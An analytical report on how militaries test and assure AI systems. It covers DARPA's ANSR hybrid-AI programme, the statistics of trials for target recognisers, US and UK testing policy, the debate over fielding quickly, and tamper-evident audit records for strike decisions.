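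The constant λ sets how much the rule matters in training. If the network gives 0.7 for "tank" and 0.5 for "vehicle", the penalty is 0.2λ, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Chiatti and colleagues call such assurances soft. The network will probably break the rule less often, but nothing prevents it from breaking the rule on a given image.

A shield layer does prevent it, by giving zero probability to every forbidden combination of answers. Treat the two scores above as independent probabilities. The four possible combinations are then:

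| Combination | Before the shield | After the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Tank and vehicle | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Tank but not vehicle | 0.35 | 0 |
| Vehicle but not tank | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The shield removes the impossible combination and scales up the probabilities of the others until they add to 1. Engineers can then prove that, for any image, the network will never report a tank that isn't a vehicle. The proof guarantees that the labels are consistent, which is useful for catching nonsense, but not that they are true. A network that labels a school bus as both "tank" and "vehicle" still obeys the rule.

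### DARPA's ANSR programme

ANSR is the largest test of these ideas with a stated military task. DARPA wanted a drone that could survey a crowded, changing city district on its own. A soldier would mark an area, and the drone would decide where to fly, work out who and what was there, and build a shared map of friendly forces, enemies, civilians and safe corridors. The drone would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that can include weapons, and a person would supervise and control its use.

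In the call, DARPA projected that existing recognition software would be right about 60 per cent of the time with a moderate amount of training data, and 40 per cent or less when identifying activities. It wanted a tenfold improvement, which for accuracy presumably means cutting errors to a tenth. It also wanted performance to fall by less than 5 per cent when testers changed the scene, for example by altering the types of vehicle and how they moved.

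Work was to take 48 months in three phases. The tests in the first phase split the task into threads:

- safe manoeuvring, assuming perfect perception;
- recognising objects and activities, with a person guiding the flight;
- building the shared map, with perfect perception and a person guiding the flight.

This helps engineers locate a fault, but a system could pass all three and still fail once its planner had to rely on the system's own camera. The second phase was to join the threads, and the third was to end with a live exercise.

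DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists eight organisations that were to develop algorithms: the University of California's Los Angeles and Berkeley campuses, the University of Central Florida, Carnegie Mellon, Monash, Vanderbilt, SRI International and Collins Aerospace. Berkeley, Vanderbilt, SRI and Collins were also to develop the assurance methods. A contractor, STR, would provide the test tasks, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory would evaluate the results.

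ANSR's public output is mostly tools and designs. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) describes HAMERITT, the simulator that STR and Microsoft built for the programme, which generates urban search missions for flying and perception. The NEUSIS search system used HAMERITT for its benchmarks. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* puts SRI's share of the funding at $5.4 million. It describes TrinityNS, a framework that combines large general-purpose models with logic programming, but reports no results. Vanderbilt's behaviour trees and quadcopter software don't count as ANSR results, because its researchers reported them under a National Security Agency award.

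As of December 2026, no programme-wide results or accounts of the live exercise seem to be public. The programme's status is also unclear. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* shows its budget rising from $9.6 million in 2023 to $19 million in 2025, then falling to $4 million in 2026. It attributes the drop to a change of budget line and "likely" to the programme nearing completion, though the second reason is an analyst's inference. DARPA's original schedule ran from January 2023 to around December 2026, but the agency didn't announce its teams until September 2023.

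The Pentagon is still funding foundational research on hybrid AI. DARPA began a programme called CLARA in February 2026. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026) classes it as exploratory work on "new foundations". In October a university group received $7.5 million over five years to develop the mathematics of combining learning with rules (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation…*). A buyer who is told that hybrid AI is assured by design should ask which design is meant and which properties it assures.

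### How closely to join the parts

DARPA and the GURU team disagree about how much the learned and symbolic parts should mix. In its ANSR call, DARPA asks for deep integration. It sketches a training method in which software alternates between adjusting a network's weights and searching for a small program, made of known components, that reproduces the same data. Training stops when the program no longer changes. CLARA has a similar aim. According to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026), DARPA officials consider it a weakness that companies currently attach reasoning tools to a language model only after it is built.

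Grosvenor and colleagues also distrust systems built around a language model, and they would keep such models out of consequential safety decisions altogether. Their remedy is to keep GURU's learned and symbolic parts separate and give only the validated reference authority over the decision.

Deep integration may produce better perception, because knowledge about the world can correct the network while it is still interpreting the image. But it blurs the boundary that makes the planner in the van search easy to verify. DARPA recognised this problem in its call, which lists converting mixed representations into something that tools can analyse as a research challenge. DARPA also asks for methods to identify "regions of no-assurance", which the proof doesn't cover. For a system that must enter service in the next few years, separation looks like the safer choice, because engineers can already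 verify the explicit part on its own.

### Whether hybrids gain both assurance and performance

*Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, from Vanderbilt University's ANSR team, concedes that the claims advocates often make for hybrids, that they are both easier to trust and better at the task, "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". Testing these claims requires comparing a hybrid with a purely learned system that does the same job, ideally one that differs only in its reasoning part. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) uses this design for image and speech tasks. Its hybrid pairs a network with a symbolic reasoning engine, and its purely learned system pairs a network with a second network.

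The clearest figures come from *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence* (Ly, Richards and colleagues, 2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study that compared hybrids with standard networks at classifying aircraft in overhead images. The hybrid's network identifies attributes of the aircraft, and a program works out which class has those attributes. Earlier training methods required a program that corrections could pass through directly, which made them slow and limited what they could do. The laboratory used ISED, which runs samples of the network's guesses through the program and estimates from the results how to adjust the network's weights.

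The hybrid was less accurate on both sets of images:

| Image set | Standard network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| RarePlanes | 92.1% | 89.7% |
| MTARSI | 92.5% | 91.1% |

These gaps mean about 30 per cent more errors on RarePlanes and 19 per cent more on MTARSI. In return, an analyst can trace a wrong answer to the attribute that caused it, such as a wrong engine count. That would help a developer fix the recogniser and an investigator explain a mistake, but it doesn't prove that the recogniser will identify the next aircraft correctly. The laboratory also used written descriptions to automatically generate the tables that link attributes to classes. This saves a lot of work, but somebody still has to check the tables, because an error in the entry for one class would affect every aircraft of that class.

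Other evidence favours hybrids. When DARPA launched ANSR, it cited a system that used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of where objects were and which way they faced. In several cases its accuracy was 30 to 40 per cent above the baseline. Another system learned to control its movements through small, verifiable programs and avoided crashing in an unfamiliar environment. The results probably differ because rules help when they add information the network lacks, but hurt when they force it to reduce a detailed image to a short list of attributes.

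GURU's results are the most striking, but they were reported by its developer and concern engineering simulation, not weapons. On aircraft shapes new to the system, the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable answer rose from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent, over 100 cases with one attempt each. This result compares the whole workflow with what came before it, so it can't show how much the rules contributed. In earlier work, Grosvenor and colleagues attributed gains to a more robust method of dividing the space around the aircraft into cells and to learned predictions of good settings.

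The test of the symbolic layer is more informative. Without it, the system scored 13 percentage points lower on a different measure, the share of the aircraft's surface where the cells were fine enough to capture the thin layer of air next to the skin. The rules evidently improved the work as well as checking it. This supports the claim, but the evidence comes from a field where the physics is well understood.

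Grosvenor and colleagues also report that a learned model working under validated orbital calculations scored the risk of satellite collisions better than four other methods, including fully fine-tuned language models. They conclude that the trustworthy design loses no accuracy. However, the winning system used a different kind of learned model from the language models it beat, and that difference may explain its advantage.

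Another of their experiments separates the learned and explicit parts better. An agent had to operate ParaView, a program for displaying simulation results, on 50 tasks with three attempts at each. The team varied the agent's knowledge graph, a readable store of facts and procedures taken mostly from manuals and tutorials. They also varied a pair of adapters, small sets of extra trained weights, one for planning and one for turning plans into commands. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of 150 when the agent also had full information about the program.

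| Adapters | Without the knowledge graph | With the knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 93 |
| Planning | 89 | 89 |
| Commands | 110 | 109 |
| Both | 106 | 112 |

The complete hybrid succeeded 30 more times than the basic agent, but adding only the command adapter produced 28 more successes. With so few tasks, a difference of a few successes could easily be chance. The graph helped more when the agent had little other information. Given only the goal, the basic agent failed all 150 attempts, but with the graph it succeeded in 37.

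## Testing, argued evidence and the pressure to field quickly

The comparisons between hybrids and standard networks all came from tests, and test results are the main evidence available for many military systems. Engineers can fly a target recogniser over thousands of tanks, lorries and buses in the places where a force plans to use it, and count its mistakes.

Supporters of this approach argue that a realistic trial is closer to what a commander needs than a proof about a model, because it includes dirt on the lens, a tired operator and a slow data link, whether or not anyone thought to model them. However, a trial covers only the conditions in which it is run, so an assurance case has to include reasons why the results justify confidence in the system under other conditions.

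### One branch of an assurance case

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a report for DARPA's ANSR programme, divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and argument. Claims identify properties of the system or its environment. Evidence is any observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim. Each step of the argument justifies a "parent" claim from subclaims or evidence, and the steps lead up to one main claim.

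Suppose the main claim is that the target recogniser, used in daylight over a particular valley, will label a civilian vehicle as a tank in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. One branch of the case might have four subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser made no such error in 30,000 independent encounters | Test logs | Many encounters involve the same vehicle |
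| The encounters resemble those in the valley | Surveys of its traffic, weather and roads | School buses use the valley, but none appeared in the tests |
| The testers knew what each vehicle was | Two people identified each one separately from ground photographs | Both people saw the recogniser's label first |
| The version in service is the one tested | Matching digital fingerprints of the two files | The vendor changed the weights last week |

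The argument must explain why these subclaims together are enough to support the main claim. The test logs support a limit on the error rate during the tests, but engineers need the other evidence to apply that limit to next week's flights.

Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be "indefeasible", which roughly means that no credible new doubt would overturn it. They also want critics to challenge it before anyone relies on it. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the 30,000 encounters involved only 600 vehicles, each filmed 50 times. If the recogniser gets a bus wrong once, it will probably get the same bus wrong again, so in the worst case the tests amount to 600 independent trials. These support a limit of about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. The team must then film more vehicles or weaken the claim.

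The recogniser's testers should also count a whole encounter, not a single image, as one trial. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted where she was going. A test that scored each image separately could miss this kind of failure.

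Two competent reviewers may still disagree about whether a case is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops with industry and other stakeholders, identifies the lack of objective acceptance criteria as a problem. It adds that reviewers need expertise in both safety and data science, and that suppliers may want to hide the inner parts of a case to protect their intellectual property. If the recogniser's supplier hid the training images, the reviewer could not check whether any of them also appeared in the test.

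Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a learned recogniser can support an assurance case as strong as one for conventional flight software. Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would rather rely on guards, but a guard that has to recognise objects usually needs machine learning too. In 2024 they concluded that training and testing perception carefully is good practice but not yet an adequate basis for assurance.

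### How many trials are enough

The 3/n rule, used earlier for collision-avoidance software, follows from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so a clean result counts as evidence against it. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 clean trials. Failures raise the number:

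| Failures observed | 95% upper limit on the rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

Testers should choose the number of trials in advance. If they keep testing after each failure until the overall result looks acceptable, their real confidence is below 95 per cent.

To have a good chance of passing, the recogniser must also be much better than the requirement. If its true error rate is 1 in 30,000, three times better than required, it has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without an error. For a 90 per cent chance, its true error rate must be about 1 in 285,000.

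Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough. If drones pass 50,000 civilian vehicles a week, the recogniser could mistake about five of them for tanks. That is tolerable if an analyst checks each report, but not if each report automatically triggers a missile strike. The case also needs a branch on missed tanks, because a recogniser that never reports a tank would pass this test.

The results strictly apply only to the version of the software that was tested. Engineers can replay the stored encounters after each update, but this is less informative if the vendor has used them for training. Running the old and new versions side by side on 30,000 fresh encounters takes less work than starting again, because people have to identify vehicles by hand only when the versions disagree. If the versions never disagree about whether something is a tank, the disagreement rate is probably below 1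 in 10,000. The new version's error rate is then at most 2 in 10,000, the sum of this limit and the old one, with at least 90 per cent confidence.

### Getting by with fewer trials

A simulator can produce 30,000 encounters overnight, but this helps only if the recogniser behaves the same way in simulation as in the field. Suppose testers check this by recreating 1,000 real encounters in the simulator, and the recogniser gives the same answer in both settings every time. By the 3/n rule, the answers could still differ in up to 3 cases per 1,000, which is 30 times the error rate the testers want to rule out. On this evidence alone, no number of simulated trials can show that the error rate in the field is below about 3 in 1,000. Simulation is more useful for finding failures, because engineers can then try to reproduce each one with a real vehicle.

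Evidence from the design process can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is only about even. But if conventional verification has already made engineers 95 per cent confident that the system has no relevant faults, they can expect roughly another 10n hours without a failure.

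They combine this with a method called bootstrapping. A new system starts with only a few copies in service, so its owners might need confidence in 100,000 hours of operation in the first year. That would take 10,000 hours of testing, or about six weeks with ten copies running continuously. Experience from the first year then supports wider use in the second.

The saving depends on that initial 95 per cent confidence, which comes from understanding how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI components may not justify that confidence. It would be hard to believe that a recogniser is free of faults when its developers know it mislabels some images, and each update makes earlier experience with it less relevant.

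Testers can instead concentrate on the conditions that seem most likely to cause failures. Suppose vehicles half hidden by trees make up 1 per cent of encounters and account for all the false tanks. The overall rate is then below 1 in 10,000 if the rate for half-hidden vehicles is below 1 in 100. Testers can show this with only 300 trials that produce no false tanks. However, one false tank on an open road would disprove the assumption that they all come from half-hidden vehicles. A targeted search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

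Bloomfield and Rushby accept that different systems are generally more reliable together than alone, but say nobody can easily calculate by how much. If two recognisers each err once in 10,000 encounters and their errors are independent, both will err together only once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this reasoning naive, because some scenes are hard for any recogniser and there is no feasible way to show that failures are independent.

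### What Britain and the United States ask testers to do

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is Britain's main policy on the subject. It distinguishes between things that teams "must" do and things they "should" do. Among the compulsory requirements:

- Teams must keep training, test and verification data separate. The developers use the test data, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the finished model.
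- Testing must cover the whole range of operating conditions, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. Teams must also show that the system behaves safely when it meets inputs outside that range.
- After an update, testers must check existing behaviour as well as new behaviour, because retraining can make a network worse at something it used to do well.
- Teams must monitor both the system's performance and its environment while it is in use.

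These rules match the recogniser's assurance case fairly well, but evidence of enough testing is only recommended (a "should"). The verification rules set no error rate or number of trials, so each project chooses its own. According to the policy, engineers often can't trace a requirement to the part of a learned model that fulfils it, which increases risk.

The cover note describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how it will. UK Defence Journal reported that each major organisation in the ministry has since appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. The Defence AI Centre has also published a practitioner's handbook, described by the law firm Burges Salmon. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) note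 that "responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must allow for training, skills and technical assurance.

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of AI in autonomous weapons, but Congress wants a standard method for assessing AI models across the Pentagon. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders a team to develop an assessment framework by June 2027. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The act lets the Pentagon set performance thresholds and counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that this could exclude powerful systems that a few people use for highly consequential work. A targeting tool used by a single headquarters, for example, might be excluded.

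In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the Pentagon's general rules for testing weapons by comparing them with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the rules for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely did not require early involvement of testers, repeated testing, digital replicas of the product or continuing feedback from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the GAO's thirteen recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

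The Pentagon also wants to buy a common system for testing AI. In March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness" under a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT. The harness would run any vendor's model through the same tasks and score the results in the same way. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) lists the requirements, which include automated attacks on the model, simulated network failures and benchmarks that vendors can't easily game.

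The harness would also compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. Peck, a Defense News correspondent, reported that the agencies want to know whether the combination does better than either alone. The comparison would be especially useful for the decision-support agent, whose benefit depends on what officers do with its advice. Companies had until 24 March to respond. No award or other outcome seems to be public as of December 2026.

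### The case for fielding first

Other officials think waiting for this kind of evidence is the greater danger. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon. In it, the department declares that "speed wins" and asks staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

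The strategy directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange for vendors to deliver their newest models to users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It also requires officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring and data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, but the strategy leaves unclear whether the board can waive its requirements. The directive has its own waiver procedure, and under the 2026 defence act the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of using it.

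The strategy retains testing but shifts much of the learning to after delivery. Officials are to give operators AI, collect their feedback within days and update the systems faster than an enemy can adapt. Hegseth argues that commercial models improve so quickly that the department can't rely on ones that are months or years old. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

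There is a good argument behind these slogans. Delay leaves soldiers with older equipment, which has its own failures. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* cites a GAO finding that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first usable capability. Real use also exposes software to problems that nobody thought to test for.

Whether early fielding reduces errors depends on how likely the new version is to perform worse than the current one, and by how much. Suppose a force passes 10,000 civilian vehicles a month, and its current recogniser mistakes 1 in 1,000 for a tank, or 10 a month. A new version would probably mistake 1 in 5,000, or 2 a month, so waiting six months to test it would result in 48 extra errors. But the new version might perform badly in the valley and mistake 1 in 200, or 50 a month. Fielding it immediately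 would then add 40 errors a month instead of removing 8. On average, immediate fielding reduces errors only if the chance of the worse outcome is below one in six.

The force doesn't need 30,000 trials to make that decision. A recogniser that errs once in 200 encounters has only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 600 trials without an error, and a team could probably run 600 within 30 days. A short test can therefore protect against a disastrous update without proving that the new version meets the final standard. Both sides of this debate tend to overlook that the size of a test should depend on the decision it has to support.

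Learning from use also requires someone to notice the mistakes. An officer may spot an error in a summary of a report she has read, but a force that strikes a misidentified vehicle may never learn what was in it. Fast revision worked on the X-62A partly because an unchanged guard and a safety pilot limited the harm from any mistake. Bootstrapping is similarly cautious, starting with a few copies and adding more only as failure-free experience builds up.

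### Whether the Pentagon can learn from use

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, accepts that many barriers to adoption needed to be removed. Certifying software as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, which makes little sense for models that change every few weeks. But it argues that the Pentagon lacks the people, computers and methods to evaluate what it is adopting so quickly, and that no board can solve this problem by waiving requirements.

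The strategy gave its seven leading projects six months to demonstrate results to their first users. According to War on the Rocks, the department missed the July deadline and has not commented on the projects' status. The June 2026 presidential memorandum added new test methods and a reserve of outside experts to the plans, but did not name an office responsible for assurance or fund the work.

The independent office that oversees operational testing has also shrunk. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered that the office's authorised civilian positions be cut from 126 to 30 and that its contractor support end within seven days. He projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing later partly recovered, but War on the Rocks reports that the office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight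 list.

The most recent public test results for Maven, a targeting system that US forces used in the 2026 Iran campaign, date from 2024. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, so it made two and a half times as many errors. The figures are weak evidence about the current version because they predate two years of development. A lower score than human analysts achieve may also be acceptable if analysts check every result.

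Checking whether the gap has closed would not require a very large test, because measuring a common error takes far fewer trials than ruling out a rare one. With 400 independent trials, a score near 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon relies too much on vendors' own benchmarks and has no independent means of repeating the comparison. The lack of an independent check weakens the case for fielding first, because supporters of that approach promise rapid learning, and whether the gap has closed is one of the first things they would need to learn.

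The strategy's own measures won't fill the gap. They track how quickly units receive AI, how much they use it and how it affects missions, and future funding will depend mainly on use and mission impact. Heavy use doesn't show that a tool is accurate, because people may use a convenient tool without noticing its errors. War on the Rocks warns that operators will avoid models if nobody has identified how they fail, in which case rushing the evaluation would slow adoption.

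*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, attributes slow adoption partly to uncertainty about how to test and assure AI. It proposes collecting evidence for each claim in an assurance case from development through to operational use. A commander could then reuse much of the existing case after an update instead of waiting for a new one. This is plausible, but the framework is a proposal and doesn't show how much time this would save.

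### What the October 2026 review found

On 14 October 2026 the GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its guidelines for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that the auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved in one project. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way.

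Most of the officials reported at least initial steps towards following six tenets that the Pentagon set out in 2021, which cover oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things. Their answers on specific points were less reassuring:

- Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the system operationally.
- Four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
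- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

A good test programme should find risks, so the first answer isn't necessarily bad news. The answers on monitoring are more worrying, because a force can't learn from failures in use if nobody is watching for them. These are survey answers, not tests of the systems, and some projects were at an early stage. The GAO did not select the projects at random, so the proportions can't be generalised to all 300. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true proportion of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction.

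The division responsible for helping projects apply the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. A working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the division was busy with guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said they had encountered problems during this gap that more collaboration could have eased.

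The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address the division's staffing needs. It presented better staffing as a way to speed up adoption. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that the GAO asked Congress to consider ordering action on two older recommendations, which concerned defining roles in AI collaboration and identifying the department's AI workforce.

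The Pentagon agreed with both new recommendations but, according to KJZZ, had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. Officials had also told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the division's vacancies during a restructuring that moved the Chief Digital and AI Office under Michael, the official who oversees the Barrier Removal Board.

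## Records that let others reconstruct a decision

Engineers who put accountability first assume that even a well-tested system will fail. If a target recogniser that passed its tests mistakes a bus for a tank and a missile hits the bus, investigators need records of the model version, the inputs it received, the rule that let the recommendation through and the person who authorised the strike. These records let them determine whether the cause was a bad image, a bad update or a careless approval. Without them, the force may punish the operator who fired the missile and leave the fault in the system.

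Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, argue that records should begin long before a strike. They divide a system's life into planning, design, development and deployment, and call for logs and records of key decisions from all four stages. Their example is a command-and-control system that proposes actions to a commander and does nothing further if she makes no decision. If an update made the system treat the lack of a decision as approval, the early records would show that its planners had ruled this out.

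*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) proposes writing requirements for such records into the contract, which sets out what a supplier must deliver and prove and who is accountable for which failures. A military that doesn't ask for logs in the contract may have to pay for them later.

### What one record has to hold

Suppose a decision-support agent recommends a strike on a vehicle that it takes for a missile launcher. An audit record of that recommendation needs at least the following:

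| What to store | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Fingerprints of the model, its settings and its instructions | Whether the tested version was running |
| Inputs | The image, and each database entry used, with its date | Whether the data were false or stale |
| Output | "Missile launcher, 0.61", with the alternatives | What the model reported |
| Rules | The clause that applied and the guard's verdict | Whether a rule was missing or badly written |
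| Display | The officer's screen, including any explanation | Whether a warning reached her |
| Decision | Who approved it, when, and under what authority | Who must answer for it |
| Action | The order sent and the time of firing | Whether the strike matched the approval |
| Outcome | Later images and damage reports | Whether the target was what the model reported |

The record has to include the model's output, even though storing only the model and its inputs would save space, because rerunning the model may not reproduce the same output. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains why. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first and then adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model does billions of such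 sums, in an order that can depend on how many requests the machine is handling. If a rounding difference changes one word of the output, every word after it can change too.

### The Army's command-and-control prototype

In 2025 the US Army found a gap of this kind in a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its platform for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril had won $100 million to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others, and said it was working in a field test eight weeks later. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo that found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). The memo also warned that "we cannot see what users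 are doing" (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, Reuters).

If a user of that prototype had moved a target's position on the map, investigators might have been unable to find out who did it. The Army also could not control who saw what or confirm that the software was secure, so even a log would have been weak evidence.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the service had worked with the developer to mitigate the vulnerabilities (Collins, 2025). In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril's software to help spread NGC2 across the force, according to DefenseScoop. By August security teams were continuously scanning new software, and every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the operational environment (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026).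 These measures mainly address software flaws. Public accounts are less clear about how fully the platform now logs what its users do.

Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, said that "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and that officials should have talked to the right people about the problem instead, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). Outsiders know about the missing logs only because Chiulli wrote them down. A conversation may well fix a fault faster, but it leaves no record of who knew about the fault and when.

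### Sealing three entries

A stored record is useful only if nobody can change it undetected. The usual protection is a hash, a short code that a program computes from the record. The same record always gives the same code, and changing even one character gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the previous entry's code.

Real hashes take too long to compute by hand, so here is a toy version. A program turns each log entry into a number, and the entry's seal is

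seal = remainder when (previous seal + entry's number)² is divided by 997

The first entry has no previous seal, so it uses 0. Suppose its number is 412. Then 412² = 169,744, which leaves a remainder of 254. The second entry's number is 275, and (254 + 275)² = 279,841 leaves 681. The third is 638, and (681 + 638)² = 1,739,761 leaves 993.

| Entry | Seal | Seal after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02: model version 7 reports "missile launcher, 0.61" | 254 | 455 |
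| 14:03: guard finds no school within 200 metres | 681 | 502 |
| 14:05: Major Hale approves the strike | 993 | 509 |

Suppose the vehicle turns out to be a bus, and somebody changes 0.61 to 0.91 to make the strike look more reasonable. The first entry's number becomes 430, so its seal should be 455, which doesn't match the stored 254. A forger could recompute all three seals to make the log look consistent, but it would then end in 509 instead of 993. Investigators can catch this if someone beyond the forger's reach, such as an inspector general or an allied headquarters, received the number 993 on the day of the strike. They can use that number to check every entry before it.

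The toy version is easy to defeat because a first entry with the number 585 would also give 254. SHA-256, a widely used hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same code as a given one.

The chain protects only what reaches it. If the school is missing from the map, the 14:03 entry is wrong, and the chain preserves the mistake. If the major refused by telephone at 14:04 and then changed her mind, the log shows neither the refusal nor a gap. Making the recorder write an entry every minute would reveal that somebody had switched it off, but not that a call went unlogged. An attacker who controls the recorder can also make it write 0.91 at 14:02 and seal the false figure from the start. The best defence against that is a second recorder on a separate computer.

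### Proving who approved the strike and which software ran

The 14:05 entry contains Major Hale's name, but that doesn't prove she approved the recommendation. A digital signature ties the approval to a secret number that only she should hold. In another toy example, her secret is 7, the numbers 3 and 33 are public, and the hash of the recommendation is 5. Her device computes 5⁷ = 78,125 and divides it by 33. The remainder, 14, is her signature. Anyone can check it by computing 14³ = 2,744 and dividing by 33, which leaves 5, the original hash. If somebody swaps in a recommendation whose hash is 6, the check still gives 5, so the signature doesn't match. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret from the public numbers.

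The operator's signature should cover the target and the screen she saw, so that nobody can attach her approval to another strike. Even then, the signature proves only that someone used her signing key. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, concede that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. They propose having officers guard physical keys that the weapon needs to operate, and filming the operator's hands on the controls.

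Trusted-hardware attestation does a similar job for software. A chip computes a hash of the program and model as they load, then signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A distant headquarters can compare this hash with that of the version that passed its tests. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes such hardware as fast, but its users have to trust the chip's vendor and the way the vendor built the protected area. An army can reasonably trust its own suppliers in this way, but a rival state probably won't trust attestations from an American chip.

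### Proving a model's computation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets others verify mathematically which model produced an answer, instead of trusting a chip. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the owner to specific weights without revealing them. For each answer, the owner then proves that the committed model produced it from a given input. To do this, the owner rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations between whole numbers and shows that they all hold.

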